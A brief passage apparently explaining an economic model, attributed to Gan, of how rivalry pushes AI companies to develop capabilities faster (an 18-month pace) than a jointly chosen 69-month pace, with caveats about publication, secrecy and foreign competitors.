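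In the model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some methods secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

Gan assumed the 18-month pace and set the strength of the rivalry to match it. The 69-month pace is not necessarily the best for society either, because the model leaves out customers' losses and foreign competitors. The model gives a reason to expect companies to move faster than they would jointly choose, but the size of the gap depends on assumed numbers.
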